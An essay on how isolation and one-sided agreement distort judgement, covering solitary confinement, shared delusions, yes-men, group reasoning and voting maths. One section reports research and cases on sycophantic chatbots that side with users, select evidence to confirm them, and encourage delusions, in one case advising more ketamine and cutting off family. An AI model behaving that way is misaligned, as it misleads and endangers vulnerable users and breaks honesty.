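The syndrome is diagnosed only in people who know their visions are unreal, so the fact that these patients keep their judgement isn't a discovery. They still need help understanding what the visions mean. In a survey of 492 patients, two-thirds had never heard of the syndrome when it began, and only half attributed the visions to sight loss. The rest suspected mental illness, Alzheimer's disease or something else. In a small Austrian trial, a psychiatric evaluation helped no more than advice from an eye doctor. The patients had apparently lacked information that a leaflet might have supplied.

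*Psychiatric Effects of Solitary Confinement* (Grassian, 2006) compares psychiatric disturbances in solitary prisoners with those in people in other restricted environments. The prisoners' hallucinations probably come more from a lack of sensory stimulation than from a lack of company, but a prisoner who is alone has nobody to help him decide whether a voice he heard was real.

### Small groups in the ice

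Unlike prisoners held alone, crews that winter in Antarctica have plenty of company, often too much, but are cut off from the rest of the world for months. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues (2004) examined 313 people after a winter at two American stations and found that 5.2 per cent met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder, mostly disorders of mood, adjustment or sleep. That figure is low, but the stations screen applicants, and the study had no comparison group at home.

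Company did not protect everyone's judgement on earlier expeditions. In 1898 the Belgian ship *Belgica* was stuck in the Antarctic ice, and its crew was short of fresh food and went over two months without sun. One sailor, Adam Tollefsen, became convinced that his shipmates meant to murder him, even though he was with them at all hours and some of them presumably told him he was wrong.

Admiral Richard Byrd spent the winter of 1934 alone in an Antarctic hut, more than 100 miles from his base, with a radio. He became weak, confused and despairing because of carbon monoxide from his stove and generator, not because of solitude. He hid his illness from the men at the base so that they wouldn't attempt a dangerous journey in the dark. But he sent them a few lines of Morse a week, and when these became slow and muddled, the men could tell that he was unwell and set out to reach him.

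Confined groups may also turn against the outsiders who are best placed to correct them. Six men who spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow in 2010 and 2011 reported about five times as many conflicts with mission control as with one another.

### Loneliness and delusion

Outside prisons and polar stations, researchers have mostly studied how loneliness relates to suspicion. In *Social isolation and psychosis*, Fett, Hanssen and colleagues (2021) gave a phone app to 29 patients with psychotic disorders, 20 healthy relatives of people with such disorders and 26 other healthy people. When the app beeped, up to ten times a day for a week, participants recorded whether they were alone, whom they were with, and how suspicious or unsafe they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

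The patients were alone at 68.5 per cent of the beeps, compared with 56.2 per cent for the unrelated healthy people. The patients felt 0.11 of a point more paranoid alone than in company, while the relatives felt 0.17 of a point less paranoid alone. Company made no clear difference for the unrelated group. All three groups were less paranoid with family, partners and friends than with strangers and acquaintances. Being with people therefore had a very small effect, which ran in opposite directions for patients and relatives, and the kind of company mattered more consistently.

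In a larger but cruder study, *Loneliness and delusion-like experiences among women*, Szalińska (2025) recruited 291 Polish women through social media and had them fill in questionnaires once. Delusion-like experiences are milder and less lasting versions of delusions that healthy people report. They correlated with loneliness at 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so each measure accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation was stronger, at 0.37, for the part of the loneliness scale called "intimate others", and weaker for the parts on wider social contact (0.17) and belonging (0.16). The "intimate others" part also correlated at 0.42 with how firmly the women held their odd beliefs.

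Neither result shows that loneliness causes delusion. A woman who thinks her friends are plotting against her will have fewer friends and will probably feel excluded. Poverty or illness might also cause both loneliness and delusion. In the phone study, 79 per cent of the patients had no job or course of study, and 69 per cent lived alone, so they had fewer chances to meet people, regardless of what they believed about others.

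Fett and colleagues tested whether being alone leads to paranoia or the reverse by looking at which came first. Being alone at one beep did not predict more paranoia within the next three hours, and paranoia did not predict being alone. Being with people they were close to did predict lower paranoia later. But three hours is short compared with how long delusions last, and with 75 people the study could easily have missed a small effect. *The experience of loneliness among people with psychosis* (Lee, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines 41 interview studies with 701 participants, in which people described loneliness, psychosis and withdrawal reinforcing one another. They already had psychosis when they were interviewed, so their accounts are better evidence of what keeps this cycle going than of what started it.

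At least one experiment supports a causal effect of feeling lonely on paranoia. Lamster and colleagues, cited by Szalińska, gave healthy people false feedback about their social lives to change how lonely they felt, and those who came to feel less lonely also became less paranoid. The participants had no more friends than before and nobody had corrected their beliefs, so the result isn't evidence that correction by others reduces paranoia.

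### How a belief might harden

Several theories of delusion give correction a larger part, and Lincoln and colleagues combine them into a single account. Suppose a man's colleagues drop him after a quarrel. The exclusion leaves him feeling that he has less control over his life, and it makes him wary of people in general. He hears two neighbours laughing on the stairs and decides that they are laughing at him. Even an unpleasant explanation is a relief when he has been puzzled, and the relief makes him more inclined to keep it. He starts to avoid the stairs, so he never hears the neighbours laugh at something else, and nobody tells him what the joke was. When he does meet them he is curt, they are curt in return, and he takes this as confirmation. After a year, giving up the belief would also mean admitting that he had avoided two harmless people for nothing. (The review offers this last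 step as speculation.)

Philip Zimbardo and colleagues tested an early part of this sequence in 1981. They hypnotised students so that they became partly deaf without knowing why, then had them work near two people who were chatting and laughing. These students became more hostile and suspicious than students who knew hypnosis had affected their hearing. The result is fragile because each group had only six students, but it fits the Walpole prisoners, who half heard their guards, and the patients with failing eyes, who did better once they knew the cause.

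The later steps have weaker support. Lincoln and colleagues report that avoidance is among the strongest predictors of paranoia in healthy people, but those studies measured both at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Treatments that get patients to stop avoiding what they fear look promising, which is indirect evidence that avoidance had been maintaining the belief. Very few studies have directly tested whether avoiding people strengthens a suspicion. The account also doesn't easily explain grandiose delusions, since a man who thinks he is a prophet has no obvious reason to avoid people.

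Patients with delusions seldom change their minds when someone corrects them. Company can even make a delusion worse if the other person shares it, or simply agrees, as a chatbot may. A lonely man who distrusts his neighbours would be less lonely with a friend who also distrusted them, but that friend would not correct him.

*Care for Social Isolation and Loneliness* (Kanemoto and Kawasaki, 2024) describes a Japanese case in which a woman in her mid-seventies believed that a painkiller her husband had recommended was causing lasting pain in her mouth, and later that he had made her take it so that she would suffer. The belief began while she was living with him and seeing her children several times a week. It grew much stronger when he went into hospital and the children had less time for her. By then her family had stopped accepting her complaints.

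In hospital a psychiatrist talked with her for between half an hour and an hour a day. He accepted that the pain was real and asked why she had taken a painkiller in the first place. She admitted that she had been in pain before. He also pointed out that she had not taken the drug for seven months. After a week she suggested that the pain might instead come from the herpes blisters she used to get in the same place. A blood test found herpes antibodies, which made this plausible but didn't prove it, since many people her age have them. The delusion faded and had not returned eight months after she went home. She had also received an antipsychotic drug, visits from her family and group activities, and one case can't show which of these helped. But the psychiatrists call the questioning decisive. She had known all along that she was in pain before she took the painkiller, the most awkward fact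 for her theory, and she admitted it when asked.

### People who stay sound alone

In 1986 Christopher Knight, aged 20, walked into the woods of Maine and stayed for 27 years. By his own account, he said "hi" to a hiker once and otherwise avoided conversation. He lived by burgling holiday cabins, which was arguably poor judgement, but when the police caught him in 2013 he gave a lucid account of himself and admitted that the burglaries were wrong. He had stolen many books and listened to the radio, so he could still learn what other people thought, but nobody could challenge his own views.

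Solo sailors have had strange experiences and still judged their situation accurately. Joshua Slocum, who sailed alone round the world in the 1890s, fell ill in the Atlantic after eating plums and cheese, and saw a bearded stranger at the helm who introduced himself as the pilot of Columbus's *Pinta*. Slocum checked the boat's position and found it on course. He later told the story as a joke.

We cannot tell from such cases how often isolation destroys judgement, because hermits who go mad are less likely to have biographers. Many people who live alone also chose to, and those who choose solitude probably bear it best. O'Keefe mentions a similar suggestion that some prisoners do better in segregation because they want less stimulation or feel safer there.

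Some people stay lucid even when they did not choose to be isolated. Edith Bone, a translator in her sixties, spent most of seven years in solitary confinement in Hungary after her arrest in 1949. She made an abacus out of bread and used it to count the words she knew in each of her languages, recited and translated poetry, and took imaginary walks through cities she had visited. She came out lucid and wrote a book. The men at Walpole tried something similar when they recited the presidents and the state capitals, but Bone had the advantage of an abacus, which let her catch mistakes in her counting.

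A routine may keep someone steady without keeping his beliefs accurate. In 1962 the French geologist Michel Siffre spent two months in a cave without a clock. He telephoned his colleagues on the surface whenever he woke, ate or went to bed, but they had agreed not to tell him the time. When they came to fetch him on 14 September, he believed it was 20 August. He was sane and had a task and people to talk to, but his estimate was 25 days behind. He could have kept track of the date if he had seen daylight or if his colleagues had told him.

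Religious orders that produce hermits have seldom trusted solitude on its own. The sixth-century Rule of St Benedict approves of hermits who have first trained for a long time in a monastery. About a century earlier, John Cassian told the story of Hero, a monk who spent fifty years in the Egyptian desert and fasted so strictly that he would not even join the others for Easter. A vision he took for an angel promised that his virtue would protect him from harm, and he threw himself down a well to prove it. The other monks pulled him out half dead, and he died two days later. Cassian says they never persuaded him that he had been deceived. Cassian advised monks to tell an elder their thoughts before acting on them.

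Scholars who work alone usually have someone to check their work, if only at the end. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years and told almost nobody, though he had a family and a university post. He didn't lose his reason, and he could catch many mistakes himself, since a step that fails will often contradict something already proved. In June 1993 he announced a proof. That summer a colleague, Nicholas Katz, was checking the manuscript line by line and asked him about a step he couldn't follow. The step had a gap, and Wiles needed another year and the help of a former student, Richard Taylor, to get round it.

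## What happens to people who hear only agreement?

Many people who are never alone still have nobody to question them as Katz questioned Wiles, because everyone they talk to agrees with them. If company were enough to keep people sane, hearing only agreement would do them little harm.

### Shared delusions

In folie à deux ("madness shared by two"), a person with a delusion passes it on to someone close to them. StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference work, describes a woman with long-standing delusions who accused her husband of having a mistress. He had erectile dysfunction, and she claimed that the mistress was stimulating him with sildenafil (Viagra) and narcotics. He eventually believed her, even though he was well placed to know whether he had a mistress.

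Lew-Starowicz (2012), in *Shared Psychotic Disorder with Sexual Delusions*, describes a married couple who had little contact with relatives or anyone else. The husband began to recover once he was away from his wife, even when doctors lowered his antipsychotic dose.

Most published cases involve similarly closed households. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) reviewed 42 cases from 1993 to 2005 and found that the pair was socially isolated in 27 of them. An earlier review had found the same in 53 of 61. These figures would mean more if we knew how many isolated partners of deluded people stay sane, but doctors have little reason to write up those cases.

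There is only weak support for the traditional psychiatric view that separating the pair cures the secondary. If it were true, it would be striking evidence that some company is worse than none. But *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* points out that the literature consists almost entirely of case reports, and doctors usually try several treatments at once. In *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters*, the second twin improved markedly after the hospital put the sisters in different units, but she was also receiving an antipsychotic. In the review by Arnone and colleagues, doctors relied on separation alone for only 8 of the 42 secondaries.

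A comparison of children counts against the traditional view that separation helps. *Shared psychotic disorder in children and young people* (Vigo, Ilzarbe and colleagues, 2019) collected reports on 48 children in 30 families. The 18 who were initially separated from the adults involved did no better than those who stayed, but they were not chosen at random, and perhaps the worst cases were the ones separated. The definition of the disorder makes the traditional view even harder to test. StatPearls advises doctors to consider another diagnosis if the delusion persists after separation, so doctors who follow this advice will record some cases in which separation failed as a different disorder.

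Arnone and colleagues suspect that many secondaries would have become ill anyway. Twelve of the 42 had another diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or depression. But in nearly all the cases the secondary had the same delusion as the primary, and two people are unlikely to develop the same delusion independently. So the primary seems at least to supply what the secondary believes. It remains unclear whether a primary can make a healthy person ill.

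### Yes-men

People in power have more company than the couples in these reports, but the people around them often have a reason to agree. In "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed that subordinates may tell a boss what she already thinks even when she wants the truth. This happens when she can't yet check their reports against the facts, and so rewards them for how closely the reports match her own opinion.

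Suppose a manager is deciding whether to launch a product that has an even chance of selling. Her hunches are right 60 per cent of the time. She hires an analyst whose research would be right 80 per cent of the time. She doesn't tell him her hunch, but promises him $1,000 if his report agrees with it.

As long as the analyst doesn't know what the manager thinks, his best strategy is to report honestly. They will agree if both are right (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08), a total chance of 56 per cent. An honest report therefore earns him $560 on average, compared with $500 for a blind guess, so the bonus also gives him a reason to do the research.

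Then she makes a remark that suggests she expects the product to sell. Remarks like this reflect her real opinion 70 per cent of the time. His research says that the product will fail, which on its own leaves a 44 per cent chance that she expects success. Taking the remark into account as well, he puts that chance at

(0.44 × 0.7) / (0.44 × 0.7 + 0.56 × 0.3) ≈ 0.65

so he reports that the product will sell. He would have reported the same if his research had been favourable, so he may as well not do any. The manager is left with a hunch that is right 60 per cent of the time. If she believes that the analyst reached the same view independently, she will think she has an 86 per cent chance of being right.

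She could drop the analyst's bonus, but that would remove his reason to work along with his reason to lie. Prendergast argues that a firm has to trade effort against honesty. Paying the analyst according to sales would avoid the problem, but sales figures may take years to arrive, and many decisions never produce a figure.

Real subordinates also flatter out of fear or ambition. Sun Hyun Park and colleagues (2011) surveyed chief executives of American companies and the people around them. Executives who received more flattery and agreement thought more highly of their own strategic judgement and were less likely to change strategy when the company did badly. This fits the theory, though vain executives may simply attract flatterers.

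Psychologists have also asked whether power itself makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. In a well-known but small experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006), 57 students recalled either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them, and then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. A third of those who recalled having power drew the E so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

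The same paper reported that people who felt powerful were more likely to assume that a colleague would detect sarcasm in a written message, forgetting that the colleague lacked the background to recognize it. Many Labs 3 (2016), a large team project, repeated this part with thousands of participants and found no such effect. Marianne Schmid Mast and colleagues (2009) had even found that people given power in an experiment read others' feelings more accurately. So there is little basis for saying that power generally makes people worse at judging what others think. It is much easier to see why power would change what others are willing to tell them.

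### Chatbots that take the user's side

Developers train chatbots partly on which replies people like, and people like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and others in the study, so the rate may be different today.

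They then ran two experiments on how such replies affect people, and added a third when they published the work in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the other, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or criticise their actions. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table gives the difference in ratings between those who received endorsement and those who received criticism.

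| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. Three-quarters of those who read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who read endorsement. Neither the tone nor the label clearly changed these effects, although participants trusted the supposed human more. They rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and often described the chatbot that sided with them as "objective" or "fair". One likely reason for the effects is that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person less often.

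These are large effects for a single conversation, especially when the quarrel was imaginary. But Cheng and colleagues compared agreement only with disapproval, leaving out a neutral condition because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been correct to think they were in the right. Nobody checked whether the participants made up with the other person afterwards.

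Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar for politics, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the praise, but the one-sided choice of facts caused most of the change in their certainty.

A chatbot can also correct people. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 argue with 2,190 Americans, each about a conspiracy theory they believed. The participants' confidence in their theories fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later.

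### A rational user and a selective partner

Even careful people may fall for a chatbot that always agrees. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, test this with a mathematical model in which the user draws perfect inferences from what she hears.

She starts out undecided about whether a vaccine is safe, and in fact it is. In each round she voices an opinion, and the surer she is of it, the more often she voices it. The chatbot looks at two news reports, each with a three-in-five chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Each report multiplies the odds by 3/2 one way or the other, so she becomes 99 per cent sure that the vaccine is dangerous only after hearing twelve more alarming reports than reassuring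 ones. If the chatbot picks its report at random, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)¹², or under 1 per cent.

In the first version, the sycophantic chatbot claims whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, true or not. If it does this every time, half of the users end up virtually certain that the vaccine is dangerous. In simulations of 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting, even a chatbot that does this one time in ten clearly raises that share. A chatbot that makes up claims at random raises it less, so falsehoods account for only part of the effect.

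The second version can give only true reports, but it chooses which ones. If she says that the vaccine is dangerous, it can give her an alarming report as long as at least one of two is alarming. The chance of that is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, compared with 0.40 if it chose at random. If she says that the vaccine is safe, her chance of hearing something reassuring is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Once she is more than about 71 per cent sure of the danger, she can expect to hear more alarming reports than reassuring ones, and further conversation tends to make her surer still. The users' only mistake is to assume that the chatbot picks its reports at random, but on these numbers roughly 15 per cent of them would eventually become 99 per cent sure of something false.

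Chandra and colleagues also model a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and allows for it. They find that she is safer but still at some risk, and compare her to a judge facing a clever prosecutor. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor designs an investigation that flags all 30 guilty people and 30 of the innocent ones, the judge will convict all 60, even though he knows how the investigation works.

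However, the risk to this informed user must be small. Suppose there are 200 such users, 100 in a world where the vaccine is safe and 100 in a world where it is dangerous. If they correctly allow for the chatbot's tendencies, about 99 in 100 of those who become 99 per cent sure of danger must be right. Only the 100 users in the dangerous world can be right, so only about one user can be wrong. This is an average over all the chatbots the users think they might be facing, and one that is more sycophantic than they expected could mislead more of them. The larger danger is mistaking a sycophantic chatbot for an impartial source, as the participants who called their chatbot "objective" apparently did.

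The chatbot is also the user's only source of information in this model. Suppose she is already nearly certain of the danger but now sees other reports that nobody has selected for her. The truthful flatterer gives her, on average, 0.28 more alarming than reassuring reports per round, and each unselected report offsets 0.20 of that. One unselected report per round would not quite stop the drift, but two would reverse it, even if she kept talking to the flatterer.

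### Delusions in long conversations

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. As Chandra and colleagues recount, within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, became convinced in conversations with ChatGPT that he had made a great mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on. According to the *New York Times*, Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. He began to let go of the belief when he described the discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance it was real at close to zero.

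Clinicians have described a few cases in more detail. Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) treated a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis, who had a history of depression and anxiety and took a prescribed stimulant. After 36 hours without sleep, she started asking a chatbot about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, and came to believe he had left behind a digital version of himself that she could talk to. The chatbot at first cautioned her, but later encouraged the search and assured her she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotics. Some months later, off the medication and short of sleep again, she went back to the chatbot and relapsed. Grief, the stimulant and lack of sleep could each have contributed, and a case report cannot separate their effects from those of the chatbot's replies.

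Nobody knows how common such cases are. The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, but that includes only the cases that came to its attention. Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, in some cases by reinforcing a delusion. That is probably an undercount, since staff seldom asked about chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, or around 560,000 of its 800 million users at the time. But psychosis was fairly common before chatbots existed, and many of these people would have been ill anyway.

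### Symptom or cause?

The obvious objection is that the illness comes first. A man who is becoming manic sleeps little, talks without stopping, and may have only a chatbot to talk to at four in the morning. One theory that Lincoln and colleagues review is that people with delusions actively look for evidence to support them, so that they can keep feeling right and in control. On this view, long conversations with an agreeable chatbot are a symptom, and without the chatbot the man would have found support for his delusions elsewhere, such as in radio broadcasts.

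This explanation can't account for the smaller effects, because Cheng and colleagues assigned participants to chatbots at random, and those given an agreeable one still became surer of themselves. But a one-point shift on a seven-point scale is much less serious than believing that the universe is false, and no experiment has shown that agreement can lead a healthy person to such a belief. Both explanations may hold for the severe cases, with illness leading someone to seek agreement and the agreement then making the illness worse.

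People who are not ill can also get carried away. In *Agent Psychosis* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher describes spending two months building software with an AI agent, hardly sleeping and feeling great about the results. He thinks that spending time only with other enthusiasts draws people in deeper. This is one man's account of a fad, but he eventually recovered from it just by noticing that he wasn't using most of the tools he had built.

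A trial could help settle the question for people at risk. Researchers could randomly assign half of them a chatbot that objects to implausible claims and suggests asking a friend, and leave the rest with the chatbot they already use. Giving them a chatbot designed to flatter would be unethical. If the illness alone is causing the conversations, the two groups should fare about equally well.

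## Why does it matter that a check is independent?

The analyst in Prendergast's example only echoes the manager's opinion, so the manager doesn't have the second opinion she believes she has. The value of a second opinion depends on how independent its mistakes are from those of the first, and in simple cases we can calculate that value.

### Counting votes

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result on majority voting in 1785. If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. This rises to 83.7 per cent with five such judges and 92.2 per cent with eleven, and it approaches 100 per cent as the panel grows. If each judge is right only 40 per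 cent of the time, voting makes things worse, and a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time.

Condorcet therefore needed his judges to be independent as well as competent, meaning right more often than not. *Jury Theorems*, a survey of such results, calls the independence assumption "highly problematic". One difficulty is that judges on a panel all hear the same case. Suppose three cases in four are straightforward, and each judge gets them right 90 per cent of the time. In the fourth, a convincing witness is lying, and each judge gets it right only 10 per cent of the time. Each judge is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of three is now right in only 73.6 per cent of cases. No panel, however large, can do better than 75 per cent, because adding judges makes the majority more likely to believe the liar.

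Dietrich (2008), in *The premises of Condorcet's jury theorem are not simultaneously justified*, argues that no single notion of probability supports both of Condorcet's assumptions, that the judges are competent and that they err independently. The example of the lying witness suggests why. The judges may well err independently within that one case, but they aren't competent in it, whereas the judges who are competent over all the cases tend to err together.

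### Judges who share their mistakes

Many judgements are estimates rather than votes, and for these there is a formula. Let each judge's error have a variance of σ², which is the average of its square if the judge is as likely to be too high as too low. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average of *n* judges is

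[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. The part of the error that they have in common remains, however many there are.

| Number of judges | Error variance if ρ = 0 | Error variance if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 2 | 0.5σ² | 0.8σ² |
| 10 | 0.1σ² | 0.64σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.6004σ² |

So two independent judges are better than a thousand who share their mistakes to this extent. Adding another 990 correlated judges to a group of ten makes almost no difference. Adding one outsider, no better than the others but with unrelated errors, would reduce the variance from 0.64σ² to 0.54σ² if all eleven judges counted equally, and to 0.39σ² with the best weighting, which gives the outsider 39 per cent of the total weight.

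People tend to make the same mistakes if they went to the same school, read the same report or listened to the same confident colleague beforehand, and AI models from different companies also share many of their mistakes. This is seldom visible from a single answer, because ten people could agree on it either because it is right or because they all read the same wrong report.

### A model of drift

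The arithmetic so far covers a single judgement, but an agent that works for a long time makes many, each building on the last. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate what may happen then.

A navigator who can't see land or sky can estimate his position from his speed, heading and elapsed time. Every hour adds a small error to those already in his estimate. If each hour's error is random with variance σ², the variance of his total error after 100 hours is 100σ², and he is typically 10σ from where he thinks he is.

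Now let him glimpse the sun often enough to remove a fifth of his error every hour. He keeps four-fifths of the error, so its variance shrinks to 0.8² = 0.64 of what it was before the next hour adds σ². The variance *v* stops growing when

*v* = 0.64*v* + σ², so *v* = σ²/0.36 ≈ 2.8σ²

The variance gets close to this level within about ten hours and stays there for the rest of the voyage. Even if he removed only one per cent of his error each hour, the variance would never exceed about 50σ².

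If navigators compare estimates only with each other and never sight the sun, the error in their average keeps growing. Suppose that ten navigators on the ship each keep their own reckoning, and that every hour each moves his estimate a fifth of the way towards the average of all ten. These moves bring the estimates closer together but don't change the average. Its variance grows by σ²/10 every hour, as it would if the ten never spoke, reaching 10σ² after 100 hours and 100σ² after 1,000.

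The navigators benefit from comparing notes. After 100 hours, each one's estimate has an error variance of about 12.5σ², against 100σ² for a navigator working alone. But they can't tell from their agreement how far off they are, because the variance of their estimates around the average settles at 2.5σ² early in the voyage and is no larger after 1,000 hours. If they all read the same faulty compass, so that their hourly errors correlate at 0.6, the error variance of their average reaches 64σ² after 100 hours, even though they agree more closely, with a variance around the average of only σ².

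If only one of the ten has a sextant and uses the sun to remove a fifth of his own error each hour, the average of the whole group eventually settles near 4.8σ². The other nine benefit from his sightings because contact spreads corrections as well as errors, provided someone has a correction to spread.

Real errors are often less random than these. Siffre's count of the days was 25 behind when he came out of his cave, so he evidently lost time much more often than he gained it. An error that always runs in one direction grows faster than a random one, and checking with others who make the same error doesn't slow it.

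### Other people's arguments

The navigators in the model only average their numbers. People can also give reasons, and a person with a good reason may be able to persuade nine others, even if that person's number alone would have little effect on the average.

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), propose that reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and to judge their attempts at persuasion. If so, people should readily find support for their own views and seldom look for objections to them, but they should be good at objecting to other people's views. Much of the evidence fits this prediction. People asked to defend an opinion in studies generally failed to anticipate counterarguments. Yet when experimenters gave mock jurors a verdict different from their own, nearly all of them could argue against it. One can accept this difference between how people treat their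 own arguments and other people's without accepting the evolutionary explanation.

One of their examples is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Many people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could break it.

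About 10 per cent of people solve the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, when they work alone. In one experiment that Mercier and Sperber describe, about 80 per cent of those who worked in groups solved it. Mercier and Sperber call the usual pattern "truth wins", because once one member understands the problem, she can convince the rest. That can't fully explain this result, since if one person in ten knows the answer, a random group of five has only a 41 per cent chance of including such a person (1 − 0.9⁵). Many groups must have reached the answer by combining ideas from members who were each partly wrong. Mercier and Sperber also cite other studies in which groups did better than their best member.

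Mercier and Sperber reject the sceptics' suggestion that group members defer to whoever seems cleverest, because the transcripts show that most participants gave up their answer only after somebody had thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong. They also doubt that people try harder in groups, since groups usually put in less effort than one would expect from their members, and paying people to solve the puzzle has little effect.

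These successes come from problems whose answer anyone can verify once they see it, such as puzzles in logic or mathematics. Groups have a very mixed record on other tasks. The benefit also depends on somebody disagreeing. When people who already agree have to discuss their view, they hear new arguments for it and no criticism, and they tend to end up holding it more strongly. Mercier and Sperber expect this mainly in artificial settings such as committees, since people who agree seldom start a debate on their own. This is still a concern because committees make many decisions.

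It's hard to tell from studies of groups whether people judge their own arguments more leniently than other people's, because other people's arguments may simply be worse. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by tricking people into judging their own arguments as if they were someone else's. They gave 237 Americans five logic problems online and asked for an answer and a reason for each. Then they showed the problems again, each with an answer and a reason supposedly from another participant. On one problem, they told people they had given a different answer from their real one, and presented their real answer, with the reason they had written a few minutes earlier, as the other participant's.

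Of those who didn't notice the switch, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 per cent of the arguments for wrong answers but only 41 per cent of the arguments for right ones, so they weren't merely being contrary. In a second experiment, the overall figure was 58 per cent. The main weakness is that the researchers excluded the 53 per cent of people in the first experiment who said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. People who had originally been right were more likely to notice, so those who remained were worse than average at the problems.

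The same participants judged the argument both times, and they had no new information the second time. They became more critical because they believed that somebody else had written the argument and that its conclusion contradicted their own. A colleague who shares the conclusion may therefore be nearly as lax as the author. Sceptical readers also reject many sound arguments, as the 41 per cent figure shows.

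### One dissenter

An objection is useful only if someone voices it. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which groups of seven to nine students said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group had been instructed to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials, and the one real subject spoke near the end. People who match such lines alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, but the 123 subjects went along with the majority in 36.8 per cent of their answers.

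Asch found this conformity worrying, but *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present their findings, argues that accounts of the experiment tend to neglect how often subjects answered independently. Roughly two-thirds of the answers were independent, and about a quarter of the subjects never conformed.

Giving in may also have been reasonable. If three people each misjudge one line in a hundred, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about once in a million trials. A subject who has the same error rate, and who believes the others are judging independently, should therefore conclude that he is the one who is wrong. In fact the others' errors were perfectly correlated, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right, but he had no way of knowing this. Some subjects did reason this way and quickly decided that they were wrong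 and the others right. But many who gave in suspected that the rest were "sheep" following the first speaker, in which case the majority's agreement was no more evidence than one opinion. These subjects probably went along because of social pressure.

Asch then varied the number of opponents. Subjects made mistakes 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. Adding more opponents made little difference, and with fifteen the figure was 31.2 per cent.

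A single ally mattered far more. When one other person gave the right answers, subjects made only a quarter as many mistakes. The ally's answers might have helped as evidence about the lines, so Asch tried dissenters who were wrong. When the dissenter chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's, subjects' mistakes still fell to 9 per cent. They can hardly have learned anything about the line from him, but they apparently saw that someone could disagree aloud without anything terrible happening. A dissenter who was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority helped less. He cut the majority's effect by about a third, and most of the remaining mistakes were moderate ones like his.

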